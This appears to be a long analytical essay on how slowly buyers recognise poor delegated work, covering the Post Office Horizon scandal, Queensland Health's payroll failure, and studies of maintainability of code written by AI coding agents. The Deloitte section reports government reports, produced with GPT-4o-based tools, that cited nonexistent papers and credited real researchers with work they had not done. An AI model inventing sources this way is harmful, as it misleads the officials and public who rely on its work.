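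The end of a contract can prompt an organization to reconsider the whole arrangement even when nothing has gone wrong. *Information Systems Backsourcing* (von Bary and Westner, 2018), a review of 31 papers, treats it as a separate trigger, though only one of those papers discusses it. Prudential's exit at the end of its five-year contract may be an example, since the date would have been the same whether Prudential had become unhappy in the first year or the fourth.

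Exit dates can overstate how long buyers take to recognize poor work, as an invented example shows. Two buyers recognize poor work after 18 months, but neither can afford to break its contract. One contract ends after four years and the other after six, so their response lags are 30 and 54 months. A third buyer is satisfied but leaves after 21 months because of a merger. The average time to exit is (48 + 72 + 21) / 3 = 47 months, more than two and a half times the 18 months that each dissatisfied buyer took to recognize the problem.

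A buyer may also discover poor work only after deciding to leave. Two companies in the review by Molléri and colleagues faced extra costs to restructure low-quality code when they took it back. Before the handover at NAV, the vendors and the new teams reviewed each system together, including its remaining faults and technical debt. An exit date can therefore set an upper limit on the delay in detecting only the problem that made the buyer leave, and other faults may come to light much later. NAV could have asked for the same kind of review years earlier without ending any contracts.

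## Dated cases from public investigations of delegated work

Managers who explain an exit to a researcher can leave out whatever embarrasses them. Courts and public inquiries can demand internal records and question witnesses, so they can sometimes date each lag separately. The cases below involve branch accounts, a payroll and two policy reports, and differ most in how easily someone outside the supplier could check the work.

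### Horizon and the Post Office

The British Post Office began installing Horizon, a computer system for sales and accounts, in about September 1999. A company that later became part of Fujitsu supplied it for use by postmasters, who run branches under contract with the Post Office. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), chaired by Wyn Williams, found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the installation began that Horizon could show false losses and gains. Postmasters began to complain about false data almost as soon as they had the system.

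The symptom lag was therefore very short. But the Post Office maintained for years that Horizon's data were always accurate, and it used those data to prosecute postmasters and their staff between 2000 and 2013. Its solicitors acknowledged three bugs in a July 2016 letter, more than sixteen years after installation began. The High Court ruled on the system as a whole in December 2019, after about 555 claimants sued.

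### Why a software fault looked like theft

At the end of each four- or five-week trading period, Horizon calculated how much cash and stock a branch should have, and the postmaster compared this with what was there. If Horizon recorded a £1,000 cash delivery twice, its cash figure would be £1,000 too high and the branch would appear £1,000 short, just as it would if a clerk had taken £1,000 from the drawer.

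To tell these explanations apart, an investigator needed to know which keys the staff had pressed. Only Horizon's audit data recorded this, and the Post Office had to request them from Fujitsu, which charged for the service (Fraser, 2019, *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”*). The judge thought consulting these data was obvious common sense. Postmasters could see their own transaction logs for only 42 days, later extended to 60. Some Fujitsu staff could also insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the postmaster's knowledge, and Horizon's chief architect confirmed in court that these could look like the postmaster's own.

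The Post Office relied on Fujitsu to determine whether a bug had caused a shortfall. This was a poor arrangement because Fujitsu's staff sometimes ruled out user error in their notes and then closed the case under a misleading code. They also discussed among themselves whether to tell the Post Office about problems.

Lottery sales provide a partial test of how much postmasters' carelessness mattered. Branches sold lottery tickets on another company's terminals, and no automatic link sent those sales to Horizon until 2012. The Post Office's corrections to branches' lottery figures fell from £22.8 million in 2007 to £11.3 million in 2010, £4.5 million in 2011 and less than £1 million in 2012. The link cannot explain the whole decline, since most of it came before 2012. But postmasters are unlikely to have become more than twenty times as careful in five years, and Fraser concluded that the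 link repaired a deficiency in Horizon.

### Four bugs with dates

The experts for the two sides listed 29 groups of possible faults. The years of effect that Fraser (2019), in *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects*, gives for them range from a few months to a decade. His *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* (2019) has enough detail to date some of the lags:

| Bug | First effects | When Fujitsu understood it | Repair |
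|---|---|---|---|
| Callendar Square | 2000 | Before February 2006 | 2006, according to the Post Office; effects until 2010, according to Fraser |
| Receipts and payments mismatch | August 2010 | September 2010 | October 2010 |
| Suspense account | Late 2011 or early 2012 | 28 February 2013 | October 2013 |
| Dalmellington | February 2010 | Late 2015 | January 2016 |

The suspense account bug dates from 3 July 2011, when a change to the way Horizon archived old records left some figures from late 2010 in the system. They reappeared in branch accounts a year after they were first entered. The two branches with the largest errors complained to the Post Office, which wrote the sums off and did not ask Fujitsu to investigate. The errors came back the following year. This time a complaint reached Fujitsu, on 25 February 2013, and its engineers found the cause within three days. The symptom lag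 was about five months. The recognition lag was a little over a year, most of which passed before anyone who could find the cause heard about the problem. The response lag was eight months.

The Dalmellington bug stayed hidden for much longer. In October 2015, a postmaster tried to record a transfer of £8,000 to a smaller branch, and the program recorded it four times. Fujitsu then searched its records and found 112 possible cases since February 2010, 65 of them in the first year and between 6 and 16 in each calendar year from 2011 to 2015. Only one had led to a call to Fujitsu's support team. The Post Office or the postmaster had corrected 108 of them at the time. On the evidence Fraser saw, no postmaster had to pay for this bug, but each correction fixed the accounts without fixing the bug. The error looked like a clerk entering a transfer twice, and the Post Office issued more than 100,000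 corrections in many of these years, so a few more would not have stood out.

Fujitsu's count of Dalmellington cases also lists fixes in April 2010 and January 2011, which may explain why the numbers fell sharply after the first year. Fraser nevertheless accepted that neither company knew before late 2015 that the remaining cases came from a bug. Recognizing this took more than five years, and the repair then took about three months.

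Fujitsu dealt much faster with the receipts and payments mismatch, a bug that affected about 60 branches. A postmaster reported a discrepancy of £109 on 13 September 2010, an engineer had written an analysis by 29 September, and Fujitsu had a patch in October. But Fraser was not aware of the Post Office acknowledging the bug before the solicitors' letter of 2016.

Fujitsu understood the Callendar Square fault but could not repair it quickly, because it came from another company's software and Fujitsu had to wait for that company to act. Fujitsu did not warn the postmasters. In February 2006, a Fujitsu employee wrote that the problem "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks".

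### What the court and the inquiry established

Fraser found that the first version of Horizon, used until 2010, was "not remotely robust", that its successor was only slightly better, and that the version introduced in 2017 was far better. Williams has since said that this favorable view of the 2017 version may no longer be wholly justified, given later evidence from Fujitsu and postmasters.

The judgment also describes a missed opportunity in July 2016, when the Post Office's chief executive asked for a point-by-point report on a blogger's criticisms of Horizon. A manager ordered an urgent review, then told the staff later that day to "stand down". The court saw the emails with the reason redacted. That month, the Post Office's board approved a strategy that described the company's IT as not fit for purpose. The solicitors' letter of 28 July still gave human error or dishonesty as the most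 likely cause of shortfalls.

Fraser did not decide who at the Post Office knew what, or when, but Williams found that a number of its employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that Horizon could produce false losses. Whether they knew affects how much of the delay was slow recognition and how much was refusal to respond. If managers understood the problem in, say, 2005, recognition took about six years and most of the later delay was refusal. If they only should have understood it, they may not have recognized it until 2016 or later. Williams intends to set out the evidence in later volumes of his report, which he said in July 2026 were still some months from completion (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*).

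Many hundreds of people had been wrongfully convicted by then, and thousands more had been held liable for losses that did not exist. About 10,000 people were eligible for compensation in mid-2025. According to the Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*, compensation schemes have paid over £1.2 billion to 9,100 people, so the response was still under way a quarter of a century after the first complaints.

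### Queensland Health's payroll

Queensland's state health department, Queensland Health, switched to a new payroll system on 14 March 2010, with IBM as the main contractor. The system failed to pay many staff and paid even more of them the wrong amount, according to *Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry* (Chesterman, 2013). Staff knew which shifts they had worked and could check their bank accounts, so the errors showed in the first pay runs.

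The department's managers had received warnings long before that. In July 2009, a project director named Price drafted a memorandum for the health minister. He wrote that a fixed-price contract had turned into time and materials, that the schedule had been revised so often that it left too little time for testing, and that the state and IBM might sacrifice quality to meet the launch date. Two of his superiors shared his concerns but considered a written briefing unsuitable and never sent it. One of them discussed the problems with the head of the department, who later testified that he had been "progressively reassured" during 2009. Chesterman concluded that Price had correctly identified a gap between what the department needed and what IBM was building.

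By January 2010, the system had not met the criteria for leaving user testing, which should have stopped the launch, but the project board decided to move it out of testing anyway. The contract was then amended to state that the system had passed. The amendment also changed the criteria so that "Severity 2" defects no longer blocked the system if there was a plan for managing them.

Janette Jones, who worked on the project, had already complained in an email that the list of defects to manage later was longer than she had expected. Chesterman thought that people were using the list as a "convenient dumping ground". The papers for the board's next decision, on 1 February, marked this item green but warned that there might not be time to fix everything on the list. When counsel asked Jones about a tester who had reported defects every day, she said she could not agree that finding defects was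 his job or the purpose of the test.

Queensland's health minister said there were 2,422 known defects at launch (Queensland Government, 2013). He was blaming a previous government run by his opponents, and his count does not separate trivial defects from serious ones. But Chesterman also found that the board had received unambiguous warnings of serious deficiencies.

The buyer knew about these defects before launch, so they were not, strictly, a delayed quality signal. They were also not latent defects, which can reopen an acceptance under the American military clause. A buyer that lowers its own criteria to meet a date may therefore get a bad system and lose a remedy.

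The payroll system's failure was fully recognized within weeks of the launch at the latest, but replacing the system took much longer. Delimiter's *Anatomy of Qld Health IT disaster* says the state's auditor had reported on the failure by June 2010, and gives an estimated total cost of A$1.25 billion. Cowan (2013) reports in *Queensland Health begins planning new payroll system* that the government began planning a replacement only in August 2013, 41 months after the launch. An organization cannot stop paying its staff while it looks for another system, so it has to keep repairing the bad one.

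### False citations in two Deloitte reports

The consulting firm Deloitte delivered two government reports in 2025 that cited nonexistent research. The Australian report reviewed an automated system for penalizing people on welfare benefits. The government had commissioned the report in December 2024 for about A$440,000, and the final version was dated 4 July 2025. Chris Rudge, a health law academic at Sydney University, noticed the false references, according to *Deloitte will refund Australian government for AI hallucination-filled report*.

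A welfare academic contacted a journalist, who told the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations about the errors in the review it had commissioned. The department demanded an answer from Deloitte by the end of the same day. The first newspaper article appeared on 22 August, seven weeks after the date on the report, according to a letter from Australia's finance department about its discussions with Deloitte. On 27 August, the journalist sent further questions about court cases cited in the report.

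The original report did not mention AI. In a corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used tools based on OpenAI's GPT-4o language model, as BusinessNow reported. Deloitte (2025) apologized to the head of the department on 14 October. It also refunded just over A$97,000, according to CFO Dive, or about 22% of the original contract value.

The Canadian report was a 526-page plan for recruiting and keeping health workers in Newfoundland and Labrador, and it cost C$1.6 million. The provincial government published it on 29 May 2025, according to its release *Provincial Government Releases Health Human Resources Plan* (2025). The Independent, a local news outlet, exposed the false citations almost six months later, in late November, in *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I.* The government had the report for somewhat longer than that, because Deloitte must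 have delivered it before publication.

At least four of the cited papers did not exist, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI errors*. Fortune (2025) reported that the plan used invented papers to support cost-effectiveness analyses and credited real researchers with work they had not done. CTV News reported that one such paper supposedly compared the costs and benefits of recruiting health workers locally.

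Deloitte said it had not used AI to write the Canadian report, only selectively to support a small number of citations, according to Particle's *Deloitte Accused of Fake Citations in $1.6 Million Newfoundland Health Report*. It promised corrections and stood by its recommendations. The province asked Deloitte itself to review the whole report, according to The Independent's *Provincial government responds to Deloitte report found to contain false citations*. An outside check came only after a resident complained to the province's accounting regulator, which opened an investigation, according to The Independent's *Accounting watchdog to investigate Deloitte over fake citations in $1.6M healthcare report*.

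Any reader can detect a false citation from the day a report is delivered by searching for the paper. The symptom lag in both cases was therefore zero, and the recognition lag was the whole delay. The false citations do not show whether the recommendations were bad. Judging those would take an expert in hospital staffing or welfare law and perhaps years of results. If Deloitte had reached the same conclusions but cited real papers that did not support them, the reports might have gone unchallenged for much longer.

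### Who could check and who had reason to look

| Case | Delivery or launch | First visible effect | Buyer's recognition | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | From September 1999 | Almost immediately | Disputed; three bugs acknowledged in July 2016 | Compensation still under way in 2025 |
| Queensland payroll | March 2010 | In testing, then in the first pay runs | Warnings from July 2009 | Planning of a replacement from August 2013 |
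| Deloitte, Australia | July 2025 | At delivery | August 2025 | Correction, apology and partial refund by October 2025 |
| Deloitte, Newfoundland and Labrador | May 2025 or earlier | At delivery | November 2025 | Review by Deloitte, investigation by a regulator |

Postmasters and Queensland's nurses both noticed errors quickly and had strong reasons to complain. The nurses could prove what they were owed from their own records of their shifts, but a postmaster's evidence of what the branch should contain came from Horizon, the system in dispute.

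Queensland's payroll errors affected thousands of people within the same few weeks, so individual carelessness was an implausible explanation. Horizon's bugs, by contrast, affected a few branches at a time over many years, and each postmaster saw only their own shortfall. The pattern could be seen only by comparing complaints. Fujitsu was best placed to do that, but it kept no full count of the bugs that postmasters' complaints had uncovered. Affected postmasters did not form an alliance until 2009.

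The Post Office rejected even the testimony of a postmaster who had trained others on its behalf. He told Fraser that he had moved £2,000 between two terminals by the normal steps and watched it disappear from the accounts. The Post Office answered that this could not happen to anyone who followed the procedure. Fraser believed the postmaster and compared the company's attitude to maintaining that the earth is flat.

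The buyer's interests may explain part of the difference. When Horizon showed a false loss, the Post Office demanded the money from the postmaster, so the fault cost the Post Office little as long as nobody proved it. The Post Office later called the litigation "an existential threat" to its business, and that threat gave it another reason not to look for faults. Queensland Health had to pay its staff regardless of what the software calculated. In the simple model of a cheating vendor, a buyer who discovers bad work wants to penalize the vendor, but that assumption fails if the buyer can pass the loss to somebody else.

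In the Deloitte cases, the governments could have checked the references within days but evidently did not. Officials read such a report for its recommendations, and they had paid a well-known firm to get the details right. An academic who knows the literature is more likely to question an unfamiliar title. Canadian journalists also had recent reasons to be suspicious, since the Australian affair had become public in August and Radio-Canada had found false citations in a provincial education report in September. Publication may also partly explain why the delay was shorter than Horizon's. Anyone could download the Deloitte reports, but Fujitsu held Horizon's error records and handed over about 5,000 of them only after the trial had ended.

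### Why public cases cannot give a typical delay

Public inquiries examine cases that went badly, and a long delay in discovering a problem is one way a case can go badly, so the delays in their reports may be longer than is typical. Suppose buyers discover 90 of 100 bad systems after six months and the other 10 after ten years, for an average delay of 1.45 years. If inquiries examine one of the quick cases and five of the slow ones, the average delay in their reports is 8.4 years, nearly six times as long.

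News reports can distort the average in the other direction. A journalist can prove within an hour that a cited paper does not exist, but would need months and expert help to show that a staffing forecast was careless. Newspapers therefore cover many faults that are easy to demonstrate, and these tend to surface early. Bad work that nobody ever recognizes as bad is missing from both news reports and inquiries.

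## Whether code written by AI agents causes trouble later

Code from an AI agent is harder to check than the citations in the Deloitte reports, because it can pass every test and still cause trouble later. Some researchers study this in experiments where they control the starting code and the next task. Others follow agents' changes through the histories of public software projects. Those histories record real work, but they rarely show why people changed a piece of code or left it alone.

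### Agents that inherit their own code

Benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems, usually start each programming task from code that people wrote. But a company that keeps using an agent soon has the agent building on its own earlier changes. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called SWE-Maintain to measure how much difference this makes.

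Each of its 100 episodes consists of three changes that developers made, in that order, to one of 50 Python projects. An agent makes all three changes, building on its own code as it goes. It also attempts the second and third changes starting from the developers' code. The instructions and tests are the same from either starting point, so a consistent difference in results must come from the inherited code. The agent never sees the tests and keeps no memory from one task to the next.

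Pan and colleagues ran five agent systems with two language models each, which gave 1,996 pairs of attempts at later tasks. The agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they started from their own code, and all ten combinations of system and model did worse. The gap was 4.0 points at the second change and 7.2 points at the third. Chance is an unlikely explanation because at the first change, where both attempts started from identical code, the results differed by only 1.8 points, in the opposite direction.

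A buyer also wants the old features to keep working. When a task counted as solved only if the tests for earlier changes passed too, the success rate was 33.6% from the developers' code and 19.6% from the agents' own, a gap of 14.0 points. The table splits the tasks by whether the agent's own code was passing the earlier tests when the new task began:

| Agent's own code at the start of the task | Number of tasks | Task solved and earlier tests passing, from developers' code | The same, from the agent's own code | Gap in solving the new task alone |
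|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |
| Already failing earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passing all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |

About two-thirds of the tasks began with code that was already failing. Part of the drop from 23.7% to 1.9% comes from the scoring, because an agent that inherited a failure got credit only if it also fixed that failure, which nobody had asked it to do. But the agents also solved the new task itself less often.

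Where the earlier tests passed, there was no clear disadvantage, since the 1.4-point gap could easily be chance. Pan and colleagues then removed the few tasks that earlier changes had already solved or that they could not check. On the remaining tasks, the agents did 2.7 points better when starting from their own code (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1). They also used about the same amount of computation from either starting point on tasks they solved from both.

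In 28% of the inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change at the previous step. In 38%, the code ran but gave wrong results, and in 26%, the tests required a name or an interface that the agent's code did not have. Some failures in the last group may be unfair to the agent. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that tests from real projects can be too strict because developers wrote them to check one particular solution. Pan and colleagues therefore looked separately at the cases with only wrong results, and the agents still solved 4.4 points fewer new tasks when they started from their own code.

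A buyer with the right tests would have rejected most of this work at delivery, so there would have been no delayed signal. But the hidden tests in SWE-Maintain come from people who knew the correct behavior, often because they had written the real change. A buyer asking for something new may have no such tests. That buyer would then accept the faulty change and might not notice a problem until the next change failed.

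### A mistake that an agent repeated

One episode comes from python_unidiff, a program that reads lists of differences between two versions of a file. The first task was to let programmers supply such a list as a string of text. The developers wrapped the string so that the program could read it like an open file. The agent, Claude Code running a DeepSeek model, split the string into lines instead. This removed the invisible characters that mark the end of each line, and the hidden tests failed.

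The second task was to make another part of the program accept strings. The same agent wrapped the string and passed the tests when it started from the developers' code, but it reused the line-splitting method and failed when it started from its own code. This left the same mistake in two places, so anyone repairing it later would have to find both.

That fault existed from the first delivery, but in another episode the trouble appeared later. The project, parse_crontab, had to run under Python 3, which lacks some names that older versions of the programming language had. The developers defined the missing names once for the whole file, while the agent rewrote only the lines that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for this task and the next one. Later code from the project's history relied on the developers' definitions, so 8 of 10 tests failed in the agent's version during a third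 task that had nothing to do with the missing names.

This is close to the insurer's problem, since the agent's narrow fix passed every check until somebody needed the general one. The harm may be smaller than this episode suggests, though, because the later code was written for the developers' version. A programmer adding it to the agent's version would probably have noticed the missing names on the first run.

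SWE-Maintain provides little evidence about technical debt that takes longer to cause trouble. The typical change was 17 lines in a single file, half of the projects had fewer than about 1,750 lines of Python, and no task built on more than two earlier changes. Eleven copies of a rule might do no harm over so short a sequence. Pan and colleagues checked whether the size, complexity or other properties of an agent's earlier change predicted trouble with the next task. None clearly did, but they had only 36 such failures to analyze. The same agent also always made the next change, and code that an agent can extend easily may still confuse a person.

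### People who take over AI-assisted code

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested whether code written with an AI assistant is harder for other people to change later. The study had 151 participants, nearly all of them professional programmers. In the first stage, 76 people added a feature to a small Java program for finding recipes, about half of them with an AI assistant. In the second, 75 other people each received one of the resulting programs at random and extended its search function without AI.

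The programmers who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 minutes for those who inherited code written without AI help. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, so the experiment does not rule out a slowdown of half an hour. The finished programs that had begun with AI help averaged 8.49 on an automated code quality score from 1 to 10, and the rest averaged 8.44.

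In the first stage, people with AI assistants finished in 30.7% less time at the median. They had chosen to work with AI, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the randomized one. There was no clear sign that their faster work made things harder for their successors.

Small differences in structure did appear. In the second stage, 55% of the people who inherited AI-assisted code made an already complex part of it more complex, compared with 31% of the others. Seven people in the first group added a long, tangled condition, compared with one of the others. However, the first group was less likely to pass many loose values between parts of a program, which is another code smell. Any problems these habits cause might appear only after several more changes, and the experiment ended after one.

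Only a third of the people assigned to the second stage submitted valid work. If bad code made some of the others give up, the recorded times would not show it. Borg and colleagues ran the experiment in late 2024, when most assistants completed lines of code or answered questions while a person stayed in charge. Their result is reassuring about that way of working, but it is weak evidence about agents that make whole changes by themselves.

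### Changes that pass the tests but not the reviewer

The insurer's acceptance test compared payouts with the right answers, and most benchmarks score agents' work in a similar way. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, asked experts to judge the same work. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging it means accepting it into the project. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects.

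METR recruited four maintainers, people who decide which changes enter a project, to review 296 changes written by five AI models. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI system had written each change. They would have rejected about half of the 265 changes that had passed a benchmark's tests, even after METR adjusted for their strictness.

To make that allowance, METR also gave the maintainers 47 changes written by people, all of which the projects had accepted years before. They approved only 68%. METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score, so a model with 34% of its changes approved would score 50%. On this adjusted scale, the models scored on average 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests.

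Some rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke another part of the program or did not solve the problem, which were functional faults that the tests had missed. Changes that failed the tests were rarely valid. When maintainers reviewed such changes for 27 problems, they found a valid solution to only one.

METR had made a similar comparison before, with one model and 18 harder tasks, but its own staff did the reviewing. The human solutions to those tasks averaged more than 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the later study. METR does not consider the two sets of results strictly comparable.

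The agents had only one attempt at each problem, whereas human contributors can usually revise their work after a reviewer comments, so many of the rejected changes might have needed only another round of work. The newest model tested was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025, and METR notes that later models might do better.

The study measures what an acceptance test can miss on the day of delivery. It does not show that the rejected code would have caused trouble later, because nobody went on to use it. In SWE-Maintain, agents had no measurable difficulty with their own code as long as it passed the earlier tests, although a maintainer might well have rejected some of that code. Both results can be right, because maintainers look after a project for years and want its code to be readable, while the agents in SWE-Maintain had to complete only one or two more tasks.

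### What happened to 484,366 flagged issues

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 302,600 commits, the recorded changes in a project's history, from 6,299 public projects. Each commit carried an explicit mark of one of five AI assistants. The researchers checked the code before and after each commit with static analysis, which searches code for suspicious patterns without running it, and attributed 484,366 new issues to the AI commits. Of the 464,900 issues they could follow, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project.

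Most of these issues are minor. Code smells, such as an unused variable or an instruction that silently ignores every kind of error, make up 89.3% of them. Another 6.0% could make a program fail, and 4.7% are insecure patterns, many of which an attacker could not exploit in the code as it stands. About 91% of the commits introduced no issues, and the rest introduced an average of 17 or 18 each. In a sample that two of the researchers checked by hand, about 14% of the flagged issues were false alarms.

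The AI commits also removed 439,817 code smells from old code, slightly more than the 432,748 they added. But they added about one and a half times as many security issues as they removed.

The survival share is easy to misread as a measure of time. Suppose issues disappear at a constant rate. If every issue were one month old, a survival share of 22.7% would mean an average lifetime of about 20 days. If every issue were a year old, the same share would mean about eight months. More than half of the issues were less than three months old:

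| Time since the AI commit | Issues followed | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| More than 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

The share of issues that remain does not fall steadily with age, as it would if programmers removed them at a constant rate. Perhaps programmers remove about three-quarters of the issues within weeks and leave the rest indefinitely. The older commits may also come from different projects and tools than the newer ones. The table does not show which explanation is right, because Liu and colleagues looked for each issue only in the latest version and did not record when the missing ones had disappeared.

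An issue can also be counted as gone without having been repaired. It counts as gone if somebody deleted or rewrote the whole file. The accuracy figures from the hand check also imply that about one in six of the issues marked as gone was still there. If that error rate applied throughout, about a third of the issues survived.

A maintainer of the program Stirling-PDF removed an unused variable the day after a Claude commit introduced it. In Intel's librealsense, GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the constant, and the error stayed for more than three weeks. A similar error by the agent Devin lasted 42 days in firecrawl. Another Devin commit, from December 2024, set no time limit for a remote server to answer, so the program can wait forever. That code was still in place when the study ended. A missing time limit can go unnoticed longer than an undefined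 name, which stops the program as soon as somebody runs that line, because it has no effect until a server fails.

Liu and colleagues did not compare these commits with human ones because, they explain, programmers often use AI without leaving a trace, so commits that look human may not be. Without a comparison, we can't tell whether 22.7% is good or bad. The older study of code smells in 200 projects found that about 80% were never removed. Those smells were mostly larger structural problems, though, so AI-written code could look better here merely because unused variables are easy to delete.

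### Comparing agents' code with people's

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) compared agent-written code with other code in the same projects. The study covered 648,959 lines from 2,794 accepted pull requests in 215 projects, about half of them from agents, and tracked each line until somebody changed or deleted it, or until the end of 2025. Nobody had touched most of the lines by then, so the study used a statistical method that allows for censoring.

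Lines of code written by AI agents tended to go unchanged for longer than lines written by people. By the end of 2025, programmers had changed 28.0% of the agents' lines, compared with 34.5% of the lines people wrote. On any given day, an agent's line that had not yet been changed was about 17% less likely to change than a person's in the same project. The difference appeared only after the first two weeks.

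The lower rate for agent code depends on how one counts. Rahman and colleagues gave every pull request equal weight so that one large change would not dominate the result. In their invented example, one pull request adds 10,000 lines that somebody reformats a week later, and 99 others add 10 lines each that nobody ever changes. The rate of change is 91% if every line counts equally but 1% if every pull request does. When they counted every line equally in their actual data, the difference between agents and people was no longer statistically significant. The difference also came mainly from Copilot and Codex, whose work people usually start and review. Lines from Devin, which its maker offers as a more autonomous programmer, changed about as often as human lines.

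Timing also complicates the comparison. Projects accepted the Copilot and Codex work later, mostly in the summer of 2025, so the months after acceptance fell in a different period. The difference almost disappeared among changes accepted by the same project in the same month, but projects rarely accepted both kinds in the same month. The labels are imperfect too. In a sample of 325 pull requests attributed to agents, people had made some of the substantial changes in 22% and all of them in another 6%.

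A line can also stay unchanged because nobody has noticed its faults. Rahman and colleagues partly addressed this possibility by examining why programmers changed lines. If faults in agents' code were surfacing late, bug fixes should have made up a larger share of the changes to agents' code than to people's. The share was 35.6% for agents' code and 32.5% for people's, a difference too small to settle the question.

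Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, tracked whole files instead of lines, 508 created by agents and 508 by people in the same 100 projects. In the first month, the agents' files received about half as many changes as the people's files. The gap narrowed from the fourth month. Over the whole period, the agents' files received 1,543 changes and the people's files 1,695, a difference of 9%. Bug fixes made up 11.7% of the changes to agents' files and 16.8% of the changes to people's files.

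The two studies' results on bug fixes therefore conflict. The large gap between shares of around 15% and around 35% suggests that the studies classified changes differently. Sawada and colleagues also left out Codex, which supplied a third of the agents' pull requests in the other study. Neither result is strong enough to show that agents' code contains more or fewer bugs.

Sawada and colleagues do not assume that a file with few changes is good, because programmers may avoid code they find hard to understand, some of the files may hardly be in use, and teams may keep agents away from their most important work. People made 83% of the changes to the files agents wrote, so most of the upkeep currently falls on people who did not write the code.

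Direct comparisons of the code also give a mixed picture. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) matched code that was probably AI-written with human code and found that the two had similar structure. The AI-written code had more comments, and other files reused it less. Less reuse might mean that programmers and agents write the same code again elsewhere, but it might also mean that the code does more specialized jobs.

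A cleaner comparison would give agents and people the same work. Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) have published a plan for one in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*. They will restore old projects to their state before a developer resolved an issue, have agents resolve the same issue, and compare the technical debt in the two solutions over successive releases. They will use only changes made before 2021 to be certain that people wrote the human solutions. They have not yet reported results.

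### Two months of extra speed

Adopting an agent can also change a project as a whole. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and 1,380 similar projects that had not. The study dated each adoption from the first appearance of a Cursor settings file in the project's history.

The study by He and colleagues used difference-in-differences, a method that subtracts the change that would probably have happened anyway. Suppose static analysis warnings rise from 100 to 150 in projects that adopt Cursor and from 100 to 115 in similar projects that do not. The estimated effect of Cursor is the difference between 150 and 115, or about 30%. This assumes that both groups would have developed alike without Cursor, and the study found no sign of diverging trends before adoption.

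In the first month, projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain was gone after two months. The number of warnings rose by 30% and code complexity by about 41%, and both increases lasted. The share of duplicated lines rose by 7%, which could be due to chance.

He et al. also estimated how each month's code affected the next month's speed, and found that more warnings and greater complexity slowed later work. If that explains why the projects lost their gain in speed, poor structure began to slow them within about two months. This is close to the few weeks that Martin Fowler's colleagues estimated.

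The brief burst may have other causes. A team may adopt Cursor just as it starts to build something large, or try it for a month and then lose interest. The settings file shows that somebody tried Cursor but not how much the team used it. Half of the projects had three contributors or fewer, so one person's enthusiasm could change the figures considerably. Some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools, which would make the measured effect of Cursor smaller than the effect of using AI at all. Passing interest is a weaker explanation for the lasting rise in complexity, although new features can make a program more complex whoever writes them.

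### Why experiments and repositories disagree

In SWE-Maintain, Pan and colleagues found that most later tasks began with code that was already failing tests, but Rahman and colleagues found that agents' code in public projects needed changing no sooner than people's. Much of this conflict comes from which code each study included. Rahman and colleagues followed only changes that a project had accepted, often after somebody had reviewed or corrected them, while Pan and colleagues passed on whatever the agent had left, even if it had not completed the task. When the agents' code in SWE-Maintain passed the earlier tests, which makes it more like accepted code, the disadvantage disappeared and the two studies roughly agree. The results from public projects therefore partly reflect the work of the people who check agents' code, and a company with weaker checks should not expect the same results.

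Complexity rose after projects adopted Cursor, while the effects in the experiment with the recipe program were small. This may be because the Cursor projects accumulated changes for months and at first produced far more code, whereas each participant in the experiment extended one program once. In SWE-Maintain, the gap grew from 4.0 points after one inherited change to 7.2 after two, which also suggests that problems can build up. But the gap grew largely because of failing tests, so it does not show that poor structure accumulates in the same way.

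Studies of repositories can also miss faults that the experiments catch, because a hidden test exposes a fault within minutes, while in a public project somebody has to run into it. If agents' faults took as long to find as the average security flaw in the older studies, about four years, only about 12% would be found within six months. Suppose the 508 human files that Sawada and colleagues followed contained 100 such faults and the agents' files contained 150. After six months, programmers would have found about 12 in the human files and 18 in the agents' files. The six extra repairs would be nearly impossible to notice among the 465 bug fixes in the study, even though the agents' files had 50% more serious faults.

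## How long drops in the quality of AI services went unnoticed

The code an agent writes can also get worse because the company that runs the agent has changed the service. The customer's instructions and tests have not changed, so nothing on the customer's side explains the difference. Anthropic has published two reports on such incidents, which include enough dates to work out how long each fault lasted.

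### Misrouted requests in August 2025

On August 5, 2025, Anthropic's systems began mistakenly sending some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a coming version that could take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, according to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers raised the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31.

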